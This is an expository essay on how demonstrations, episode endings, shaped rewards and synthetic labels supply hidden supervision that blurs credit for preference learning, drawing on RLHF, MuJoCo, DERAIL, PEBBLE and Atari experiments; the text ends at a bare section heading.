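# Hidden auxiliary supervision and the credit given to preference learning

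## What preference feedback is, and what else can teach an agent

Preference feedback consists of judgements about which of two behaviours or answers is better. A person, a program or another AI model can make these judgements. Developers use them when they want a system to do something that nobody can score with a formula. Chatbots are a familiar example of the result.

Systems trained on preference feedback nearly always learn from something else too, such as worked examples or an enormous body of text. Auxiliary supervision is the general name for any source of information about the task, other than the preference feedback under study, that reaches the system in training. When such a system does well, people usually credit the preference feedback, but how much of the improvement came from it is an open question. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025)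 traces the field to the hope of solving hard problems with preference signals alone, and concedes that it is still hard to say what the training gives a language model.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Systems usually learn from preference feedback through reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that picks actions, to collect more reward. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it flips the heater on and off at random. After many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

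An engineer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and their solution was to learn the reward from comparisons in three steps.

The first step is to collect pairs for people to compare. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People typically took three to five seconds to answer. With language models, the judge compares answers to the same prompt. Comparisons are popular because people give them more consistently than marks out of ten, but they are still noisy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts. On two of the tasks,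 the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The second step is to fit a reward model, which gives each behaviour or answer a score. The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

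Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability that the judge picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B.

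Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so comparisons can teach a reward model that A beats B without teaching it whether either is good.

The third step is to optimize the policy against the reward model by reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues started from untrained networks and ran all three steps at once, sending new clips to the judges as the agent changed. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes found behaviour that the reward model overrated. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

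Language models begin from a model that already writes fluently, and developers add a penalty for drifting away from it. Ziegler and colleagues used the adjusted reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, ρ the starting model and π the model in training. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the new model has become ten times as likely to give some answer, that answer loses about 1.15 points, more than the whole gap between A and B above. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give the usual reason for the penalty: a policy that wanders too far can exploit the reward model's mistakes. They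 also cover direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

The penalty also affects how much credit preference feedback deserves. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues wanted a model to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They asked people to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the starting model 86% of the time. Preference feedback succeeded here with few comparisons, but they did not have to teach the model to write English or stick to the subject.

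### The other teachers

Auxiliary supervision can arrive through at least six channels:

- Demonstrations are recorded examples of the task for the learner to copy. Before the open model Tülu 3 saw any preference pairs, its developers trained it on about a million example answers, most of them synthetic and drawn from models such as GPT-4o, by Lambert's account.
- An imitation term is a part of the training loss that rewards copying demonstrations while the rest optimizes the learned reward. A game-playing agent might lose points, all through its training, whenever it ranks another move above the expert's.
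- Hand-designed primitives are skills or rules that engineers wrote and the learner only selects or triggers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot helicopter with a built-in routine that takes over and gains altitude whenever the machine gets too close to the ground.
- A shaped reward pays for intermediate progress as well as final success. The thermostat would have one if it earned a little for every degree nearer to 70.
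- The training dataset can hold the answer by itself. If a driving agent learns only from recordings of careful drivers, and the method keeps it close to those recordings, it may drive carefully under almost any reward.
- Pretraining is the earlier, general training on a large body of data, as with the fluent starting model in Ziegler's experiments.

The first channel, training an agent to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, is called behavioural cloning or, for language models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The channels also overlap. Liu and colleagues note that the starting model in the drift penalty has typically already been through SFT. In that case the demonstrations influence the policy twice, by setting where it starts and, through the penalty, by keeping it near there.

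Using these channels is legitimate. Developers use them because they work, and papers generally describe them. But one-sentence summaries often mislead by mentioning only the preferences.

Lambert's account of language models shows why it is hard to settle how much credit preference training deserves. After ChatGPT's release, many companies doubted that they needed it, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. (Instruction tuning is SFT on examples of questions and requests with good answers.) He thinks the evidence since then has gone firmly against that view. Yet he also writes that preference training needs a strong starting point, and that modern models trained this way always go through instruction tuning first. So although a model is worse without preference training, preference training may not work without the examples used in instruction tuning.

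### Dividing the credit

Suppose researchers train an agent four times and measure its success rate under each condition: with neither demonstrations nor preferences, with demonstrations only, with preferences only, and with both.

| | Without preferences | With preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | 0 | 10 |
| With demonstrations | 40 | 90 |

Preferences add 10 points when they are the only teacher and 50 on top of demonstrations. Demonstrations add 40 points alone and 80 on top of preferences. The two separate effects come to 50, but the joint effect is 90. The missing 40 is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that neither component produces alone:

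90 − 40 − 10 + 0 = 40.

An interaction like this may arise because an agent that acts at random gives the judges two useless clips to choose between, so their choices can teach it very little. Once demonstrations have made the agent nearly competent, some clips are better than others in ways that matter.

An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures the change, credits the 40 that appears only when both components are present to whichever was added last. If preferences are added first, they get credit for 10 and demonstrations for 80. If demonstrations are added first, they get credit for 40 and preferences for 50. The same problem occurs in processor design. *Concorde* (2025), a method for predicting processor speed, includes a case in which two parts of a chip are cut down one after the other. In one order, the first cut seems almost harmless and the second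 seems to cause nearly all the slowdown, but reversing the order changes how much is attributed to each part.

One remedy is to average over the orders. Preferences then get (10 + 50) / 2 = 30 points, and demonstrations get (40 + 80) / 2 = 60. This average is the Shapley value, from a 1953 result in game theory. With two components, it gives each its solo effect plus half of the interaction. *Compositional RL* (2026) uses it to divide credit among cooperating language models and lists the four conditions that no other rule satisfies together. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes anything gets zero, and shares add when games are combined. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the Shapley value to AI progress as a whole, crediting 60–95% of the performance gains in pretraining from 2012 to 2023 to greater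 computing power and 5–40% to better algorithms.

The average is a fair way to assign credit, but it is of little use for most practical decisions. The relevant figure is 50 points for a team that already has demonstrations and is deciding whether to pay for comparisons, and 10 points for a team that has no demonstrations. Neither team would gain the average of 30 points.

All of these figures need all four cells of the table. Many comparisons have only two, the full system and a baseline with neither ingredient. Here that would mean 0 and 90, and those two numbers are compatible with very different stories:

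| Demonstrations only | Preferences only | Interaction | Averaged credit to demonstrations | Averaged credit to preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 90 | 90 | −90 | 45 | 45 |

The preferences contribute nothing in the third row and produce the whole gain in the fourth. In the last row either ingredient alone would have been enough, so the interaction is negative. If a paper reports only "both" and "neither", its readers cannot tell which row applies. Averaged credit is also limited, because it is the same in the first two rows, 60 points to 30, even though the ingredients depend on each other in one and their effects add up independently in the other.

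Adding the demonstrations-only run helps a great deal because it gives the 50 in the original example, which for many purposes is the number people want. The preferences-only cell is still empty, and it can be hard to fill for language models. Lambert points out that most of the preference pipeline, starting with the collection of the pairs, cannot run unless the model has a basic ability to follow instructions. The label "neither" is also imprecise, because a language model with no SFT and no preference training has still been trained on much of the internet.

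The number of training runs required is another obstacle. *HyperSHAP* (2025), a tool for explaining which training settings matter, contrasts the common practice of switching settings one at a time with scoring every subset, which captures interactions between settings. The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so preferences and the six channels above would make 128 combinations, not counting repeat runs to check for luck.

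### Why it matters when nobody can demonstrate the task

The division of credit may matter little to someone who only wants a better chatbot, but it matters much more for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot judge well unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* framed the problem as one of time, since a person cannot spend hours inspecting every office that a cleaning robot has tidied. Later work focuses on ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) seeks supervision that stays reliable after models reach and pass broadly human-level performance. The proposals include debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and schemes that break a hard evaluation into easier ones, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts. *Comprehension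 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Preferences are attractive here because judging is often easier than doing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this as an assumption of its research programme, and argues that even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source. Christiano and colleagues likewise wanted to handle tasks that people may be unable to demonstrate but can recognize when done right. For such a task, the two-by-two table has no bottom row. The system gets the 10 points in the top row, and the score of 90 is no evidence that it would get more.

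Bowman and colleagues include this restriction in their proposed test, which is based on an earlier idea called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants must then get the model to do the task well without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts grade the result at the end. Adding expert demonstrations to the training data would invalidate the experiment, however good the final score.

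It matters what the demonstrations contained. Someone who could never prove a hard theorem can still show a model how to lay out a proof, and such examples will remain available however capable the models become. Leike and colleagues themselves allow that imitation might serve as a stepping stone. But demonstrations of the skill itself come from a person or model that could already do the task.

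## Episode endings and shaped rewards in simulated robot tasks

In their experiments with simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues wanted the agent to learn only from comparisons, so they hid the benchmark's own reward from it. But in many simulated tasks an episode, meaning one attempt, ends as soon as the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from the ending alone that it should stay on its feet. The researchers called this a "subtle source of supervision" and removed it by making every episode the same length. They replaced the early ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of postures, which the agent could learn about only through the comparisons. In Atari games they also blacked out the score display, because a network could have read the reward off the screen.

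The robot experiments covered eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot called Ant run. On each task, people made 700 comparisons between clips. In parallel runs, a program made 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by adding up the true reward in each clip and picking the clip with the larger total. Researchers call these labels synthetic. Other agents trained directly on the true reward, as a baseline.

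With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the baseline on all eight tasks, and with 1,400 synthetic labels they slightly exceeded it. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The human results are less certain because each comes from a single run, while the other curves average five, and because one of the researchers replaced the hired judges on two tasks. Still, this is good evidence for preference feedback, because the experiment had removed the other obvious sources of supervision.

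Ant was an exception, with human labels clearly beating synthetic ones. This is probably because the judges had written instructions to prefer whichever robot was standing upright and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. The hidden reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but the judges' rule worked better. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, the instructions ranked a clip where the arm stayed at a medium distance above one where it was near for part of the time and far for the rest. Engineers write similar rules about intermediate progress into shaped rewards, and here the judges passed them on to the agent through their labels.

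Christiano and colleagues published no runs that kept the early endings, so their results don't show how much the endings would have helped. Later experiments with other algorithms give some idea.

### Why an ending teaches

If an episode ends when the robot falls, reinforcement learning with a constant reward of +1 per step will teach the robot to stay up, although the reward contains no information about balance. A robot that falls after 20 steps collects 20 points, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000. If the reward is −1 per step, the robot learns to fall early because it loses fewer points that way. If the episode ends when an agent reaches a goal, the agent learns from the −1 reward to get there quickly.

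The general formula is short. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ a little below 1, a constant reward c over T steps is worth

c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ).

An agent that receives a constant reward c at every step earns a total of cT over an episode of T steps. This total grows with T when c is positive and falls when c is negative. In episodes of fixed length, every behaviour earns the same total, so the agent learns nothing from the reward. When the length can vary, all the useful information comes from the engineers who decided when an episode should stop.

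Comparisons are poorly suited to determining the sign of c because they depend only on the difference between two scores. When clips are of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change that difference. But the constant can make a positive reward negative, which can lead an agent to end the episode early instead of surviving.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that exposes this problem. The agent can shuttle between two states until a ten-step limit, or move to a third state, which ends the episode. In one version the reward is +1 in every state, so the agent should keep shuttling, while in the other it is −1 in every state, so the agent should end the episode. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long episodes will do well on the first version and badly on the second.

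The researchers ran an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method 15 times on each version, with synthetic labels. Some runs reached expert level and others did no better than random. All the clips had the same length and therefore the same total reward, so the labels gave the agent no information. It kept whatever reward its network happened to start with. The preferences therefore contributed nothing to the successful runs on these tasks, though anyone judging by the score alone would have credited them.

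On another *DERAIL* task, the preference learner's success did come from preference feedback. An expert demonstrates how to reach the best endpoint of a branching path, but the learner starts on a different branch, where the expert's choice is wrong. The algorithms that learned from demonstrations failed, while the preference learner succeeded because it could compare the endpoints it could reach.

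### Survival bias and termination bias

Researchers first studied these biases closely in adversarial imitation learning, a way of learning from demonstrations. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent receives a higher reward for actions with a higher D. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative and so favours long episodes, an effect called survival bias. Another is log D, which is never positive and creates termination bias by favouring short episodes.

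In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) worked through a three-state example of survival bias. The expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal. By their calculation, the positive reward is about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the last and almost nothing for stepping back. With γ at 0.99, the expert's route gives a total of about 0.77. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move before finishing collects about 1.06, so it can get more reward than the expert by delaying its arrival at the goal.

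They then froze the discriminator at D = 0.5 for every move, which made the reward a positive constant, and gave the agent no demonstrations. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, although they had made cloning harder by keeping only every twentieth step of the demonstrations. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

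A later set of experiments nearly completes the two-by-two table for demonstrations and endings. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, trained agents on five small grid worlds. Some agents received a constant negative reward and no demonstrations, while others received the negative reward log D from a discriminator trained on 1,000 expert episodes.

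| Task | What ends the episode before time runs out | Success with constant negative reward | Success with negative reward learned from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 25% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, of which only the red one counts | 38% | 93% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65% | 85% |
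| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, though the red one should come first | 0% | 83% |

A constant positive reward never succeeded on any of the five tasks. In the Empty task, the demonstrations added nothing because the agent had already learned what to do from the rule for ending the episode. In RedBlueDoors, that rule was useless by itself because an agent trying to end the episode quickly opens the blue door at once. These figures come from only three training runs per condition, and the text of the paper gives the GoToDoor score as 25%, which an agent would get by heading for the nearest door, instead of 38%. The contrast between the top and bottom rows is too large for these details to matter.

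Kostrikov and colleagues proposed correcting the bias by learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. This helps when the expert's and the agent's episodes rarely end for different reasons. It can fail when episodes have several possible endings. On GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues measured 26% success with this method and 97% with a reward that can be either positive or negative.

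Episode endings still leak information after the bias is removed, however. The documentation for imitation, a software library for these algorithms, objects that the correction merely lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally. According to the maintainers, an agent can solve two popular test tasks, MountainCar and CartPole, by learning "a single bit", the sign of the reward. By default, their library therefore stops with an error if someone trains a preference learner or an adversarial imitator on episodes of varying length. The maintainers allow exceptions but want researchers to disclose them prominently. For example, if the task is to solve a Rubik's cube and an episode ends when the robot falls over, the ending gives away very little of the solution.

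### Engineers' rewards inside the labels

Fixed-length episodes remove one source of hidden supervision, but synthetic labels can introduce another. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced a method of the same name that learns from fewer comparisons, and *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) then provided a benchmark for such methods. Both papers used two standard collections of simulated tasks, with walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. In both, a program generated the labels from each task's built-in reward. *B-Pref* deliberately used dense rewards, which are given throughout an episode, rather than sparse ones, which are given only for success.

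Meta-World's Button Press task shows how an engineer's reward shaping can reach an agent through such labels. A dense reward for the task might rise as the gripper nears the button and rise again as the button goes in. Suppose the gripper moves from 30 centimetres away to 20 in clip A, and drifts from 30 to 35 in clip B. Neither clip shows a press, so a reward for success alone would give both zero and the program would have no basis for choosing. With the dense reward, it picks A. After thousands of such choices, the reward model gives the agent more reward for approaching the button, so the agent learns from the engineer's idea of progress without ever seeing the formula.

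A person would probably pick clip A as well, so synthetic labels are not always more helpful than human ones. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences beat one trained on the game's score. But a program can label clips without fatigue and detect a difference of a millimetre. The PEBBLE experiments used clips of only ten time steps on Meta-World, and up to 50,000 labels for the two tasks with the largest budgets. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, one person would need between 42 and 69 hours to make 50,000 comparisons.

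Lee and colleagues also used new reward functions for Meta-World, which they describe as "nicely normalized" and as making the tasks stable. Improving the reward in this way helps an agent trained directly on it, and can also help one trained on labels computed from it.

### What PEBBLE added

PEBBLE addresses the problem of useless clips early in training. *DERAIL* has an extreme example, a path with ten two-way choices where a single mistake leads to a dead end, so a random agent gets through once in 1,024 attempts on average. The preference learner often failed to find the correct route, while most of the algorithms that learned from demonstrations could copy it.

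Instead of demonstrations, PEBBLE uses a period of exploration before the first comparison. The agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

r(s) = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among visited states).

Maximizing this reward increases the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely they are spread. The agent learns to move in varied ways, so the teacher has more distinct behaviours to compare. The exploration reward contains no information about which behaviour the teacher wants.

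The other addition is relabelling. PEBBLE stores the agent's past experience and trains on it repeatedly, which greatly reduces the simulation needed. Each stored step has a score from the reward model as it was at the time, but the model keeps changing, so PEBBLE rescores the whole store after every reward model update. Otherwise, the agent would learn from a mixture of current and outdated scores.

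Lee and colleagues tested the two additions on Quadruped-walk, a four-legged walking task, with 1,400 synthetic labels and ten runs per condition. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and exploration before the comparisons further improved learning speed and the final result. The full method matched an agent trained on the true reward with the same underlying algorithm. On the three locomotion tasks, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method performed worse than its own true-reward counterpart, even with up to 2,100 labels. Adding the exploration phase improved the older method's performance on two of the three tasks.

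These comparisons keep the preferences and change other parts of the training, so they can show that the two additions make labels go further, but not how much of the whole score comes from labels and how much from exploration. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example of the same effect. Its reward model also learned to predict what would happen after each action, which requires no labels. Scores are performance averaged over training, where 1 represents an agent trained on the true reward. On Walker-walk, PEBBLE scored 0.21 with 50 labels and 0.74 with 500. Adding the prediction task to the 50 labels raised the score to 0.66, almost as large a gain as from 450 extra labels.

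The gain did not extend to the two Meta-World tasks in the comparison, where the same version collapsed. A variant with a different training loss did raise the Button Press score from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 labels. Plain PEBBLE scored only 0.28 on Sweep Into, another Meta-World task, with 10,000 perfect labels.

### Imperfect teachers

Real people do not add up rewards without error, so B-Pref has six simulated teachers. One is perfect, and each of the others departs from it in one respect:

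- The stochastic teacher picks the better clip with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, so close calls are nearly coin tosses.
- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers at random.
- The skipping teacher discards pairs in which neither clip earns enough reward.
- The equal-preference teacher declares a tie when the totals are close.
- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next, so the first of 50 steps has about 0.6% of the weight of the last.

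Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method with these teachers, using the exploration phase for both. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and equal-preference teachers. On Quadruped-walk, ties and skipped pairs even led to better training than perfect answers. But both methods often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Softening the labels, so that the reward model treated each one as less than certain, helped only marginally.

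A 10% error rate is low for human judgement, so success with a perfect teacher is weak evidence that a method will work with people. Even the imperfect teachers start from the engineers' dense reward and then distort it. None of them simulates a person who has a different idea of what the robot should do, or who overlooks progress that the reward measures.

B-Pref gives a good defence of simulated teachers. With human judges, researchers have no exact score for the finished agent because they cannot observe the reward a person has in mind. With a program as the teacher, they can measure the true return, repeat an experiment ten times and change one kind of error at a time. B-Pref left out sparse rewards because the difficulty of finding any reward would have confused the comparison between methods. This is the right choice for comparing algorithms. But B-Pref normally scores an agent as a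 fraction of what reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. A high fraction shows that preference comparisons can transmit a reward that already exists, but it is much weaker evidence that they can replace the work of designing one.

### People and sparse rewards

Tests with human judges avoid this objection when no reward exists for the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. In the PEBBLE experiments, 50 comparisons taught a backflip and 200 taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Another 200 corrected a simulated walker that had scored top marks under the engineers' reward while using only one leg. No reward formula for these behaviours could have leaked through the labels. However, the judges were the researchers, and they showed the results in videos instead of scoring them. None of the PEBBLE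 tests with human judges covered the Meta-World tasks, which used the most synthetic labels.

Later studies have often kept the scripted teachers. *RIME* (2024), a method for coping with wrong labels, takes its teachers from B-Pref. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still computes many of its labels from the environments' rewards, but it also uses human datasets, one with just 100 pairs.

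Other recent work adds more help when the labels are poor. *TREND* (2025) reports that up to 40% of the labels from vision-language models, which process both images and text, can be wrong. It uses three reward models that select cleaner labels for one another, along with demonstrations. *OHP-RL* (2026) trains real robots on manipulation tasks with sparse rewards and treats a person's interventions as preference signals. It reports faster learning and less need for intervention. But an intervention also corrects the robot, so it can teach the robot what to do as well as what the person dislikes.

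The strongest recent result with human preferences comes from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). Its annotators name a quality, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two attempts on that quality alone. Across four real and two simulated tasks, the method beat sparse-reward and ordinary preference methods by 38 percentage points. The reward model learned to score intermediate progress without anyone dividing the tasks into stages. The shaping here came from the annotators' comparisons, which required more from them than an overall preference between two attempts.

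## Atari games learned from demonstrations and preferences together

Demonstrations are a more open kind of help than early endings or shaped rewards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the fullest early test of how much demonstrations add. They trained agents on nine Atari games with demonstrations, preferences, or both.

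They added demonstrations to the method of Christiano and colleagues for two reasons. The method produced useless clips early in training, and comparisons convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time by their estimate.

How much the preferences contributed depended on the game. They accounted for nearly all of the agent's performance in Pong and Enduro, but produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye without demonstrations.

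### How the demonstrations reach the agent

An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues had already used these recordings in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) to develop an algorithm that learns from both demonstrations and the game's true score. Ibarz and colleagues kept the algorithm but replaced the true score with a reward model trained on comparisons. In this setup, the demonstrations influenced the agent in up to four ways.

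Before the judge gives any preferences, the agent pretrains on 20,000 batches of demonstrations, while the reward model is still untrained and gives small random scores. The agent then plays the game, and the judge's first 500 comparisons are between clips of this play, so the demonstrations also affect what the judge sees. Once those labels have trained the reward model, the agent trains on another 60,000 batches of demonstrations, this time with learned rewards attached.

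The demonstrations also stay permanently in the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which the agent keeps learning, while new steps of the agent's own play replace its oldest ones. The agent samples a step more often if its last prediction there was badly wrong, and Ibarz and colleagues added a bonus of 3 to the priority of every demonstration step. If the prediction was off by 0.1 on both a demonstration step and one of the agent's own, their priorities are 3.1 and 0.1. The sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the priority, so the agent samples the demonstration step about 5.6 times as often.

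The third route is an imitation term in the loss, which applies throughout training whenever the agent samples a demonstration step. The agent makes one update for every four steps, so 50 million steps of play give about 12.5 million updates, compared with 80,000 in pretraining.

In one version of the experiment, the demonstrations also trained the reward model. A program paired each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 comparisons with a random clip of the expert and labelled the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 labels without any work for the judge.

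### The margin in the imitation term

For each action a in a situation s, the agent's network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking that action. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Training minimizes

J(Q) = J_PDDQn(Q) + λ₂ J_E(Q) + λ₃ J_L2(Q).

J_PDDQn is where the learned reward comes in. It pushes the value of an action towards the reward that follows plus the slightly discounted value of the best next action. J_L2 keeps the network's weights small, and the λs set how much the other terms count. J_E is the imitation term:

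J_E(Q) = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the expert's action, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network assigns a value of 2.0 to jumping, 1.5 to running left and 0.4 to standing still. Adding the margin raises the two alternatives to 2.5 and 1.4. The largest value is now 2.5, which is 0.5 more than the value of jumping, so the loss is 0.5 even though the network already ranks jumping first. The loss reaches zero only when the network's value for jumping exceeds its value for each other action by at least 1.

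The learned reward doesn't appear in J_E, so no judgement about the clips can change it. The margin is also 20 times the typical variation in the reward for one step, because Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05. Action values add up rewards over many steps, so preferences can still outweigh the margin, but only if they create a substantial difference between the values of actions.

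Hester and colleagues added the term because recordings show only the actions that the expert took, so the network has no evidence about the others and may value them far too highly. Ordinary training then spreads the error, because each update uses the highest value in the next situation. The margin lowers the values of the untried actions. When they removed the term, agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Two rival methods that stored demonstrations in the buffer without an imitation term also did much worse than two methods that had one.

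### Scores with and without each ingredient

Ibarz and colleagues compared four conditions: imitation only, preferences only, demonstrations with preferences, and demonstrations with preferences and automatic labels. The imitation agents did no reinforcement learning. The others played for 50 million steps and learned from 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. In most runs, a program with access to the true score provided these labels. Each result is the average of three runs.

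The table below uses the runs with 6,800 labels. The imitation scores come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings but a slightly different training setup.

| Game | Expert's average | Imitation only | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
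| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | No gain from extra labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues found that combining demonstrations with preferences beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, though in some games only with certain numbers of labels. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combination won in seven of the nine games. It won under every condition in six games.

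This comparison changes two things at once, because the combined agents had both the preferences and 50 million steps of practice. The missing control would keep the demonstrations, the imitation term and the practice, but replace the learned reward with an uninformative one, such as zero or random numbers. Such an agent might well beat plain imitation. Hester and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training action values to be consistent with one another improves imitation even without a reward. The lack of this control matters in games where preferences alone failed, but little in Beamrider, where they reached 3,000 points.

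### Which ingredient earned the gain

In four games, the preferences deserve the credit. Pong agents won by 19 points with or without demonstrations, although the expert lost by an average of 8. In Enduro, demonstrations lowered the score from 1,600 to 1,200 because the expert drove worse than the trained agents. The Breakout recordings never showed tunnelling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it, and the automatic labels hurt performance. In Beamrider, agents trained on preferences alone scored 3,000 with 6,800 labels and 4,000 with half as many, so the 4,100 scored with both preferences and demonstrations is not clearly an improvement.

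Ibarz and colleagues point out that their agents became superhuman in Pong and Enduro, which even perfect imitation could not have achieved. This is a sound argument for learning from preferences, but a weaker one for combining preferences with demonstrations, since agents without demonstrations did at least as well.

Montezuma's Revenge is the best candidate for an interaction between demonstrations and preferences. The player has to get past a series of traps before scoring at all, and agents trained on preferences alone never started scoring. Imitation alone scored 576, and the combination scored 3,000. If an untrained agent scores about zero, roughly 2,400 points appeared only when demonstrations and preferences were used together, though practice may account for part of that. Preferences alone failed because the agent didn't explore enough. Hester and colleagues trained an agent without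 demonstrations on the game's true score, which is at least as informative about the goal as any judge could be, and it averaged only 0.1 points.

Hero probably belongs in the same group as Montezuma's Revenge. Extra labels did not help in Hero without demonstrations, and combining demonstrations with preferences scored about six times as much as imitation alone. Exploration is less of an obstacle in Hero, though, since an agent trained on the true score without demonstrations reached 22,290.

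The high score in Private Eye should be credited to the demonstrations. Imitation scored 43,048, and adding ordinary preferences lowered the score sharply. Rewards in this game are so rare that most pairs of clips tie at zero, which leaves the reward model little to learn from. Adding automatic labels raised the score to 52,000. These labels have the form of preferences, but they convey only that the expert's play is better than the agent's, which is information from the demonstrations.

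Q*bert provides only weak evidence for an interaction between demonstrations and preferences. The combination did better with 1,133 labels than preferences alone did with 6,800, but the demonstrations may have made up for an algorithm that learned this game poorly from preferences. Christiano and colleagues used an older reinforcement learning algorithm and reached 13,000 with 5,500 labels and no demonstrations, close to the combination's 14,000. With preferences alone, the older algorithm also scored higher in Beamrider, by 10,000 to 3,000, but the newer one scored higher in Enduro, by 1,600 to zero. Preferences-only scores therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as the preferences.

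### Phasing out the imitation term

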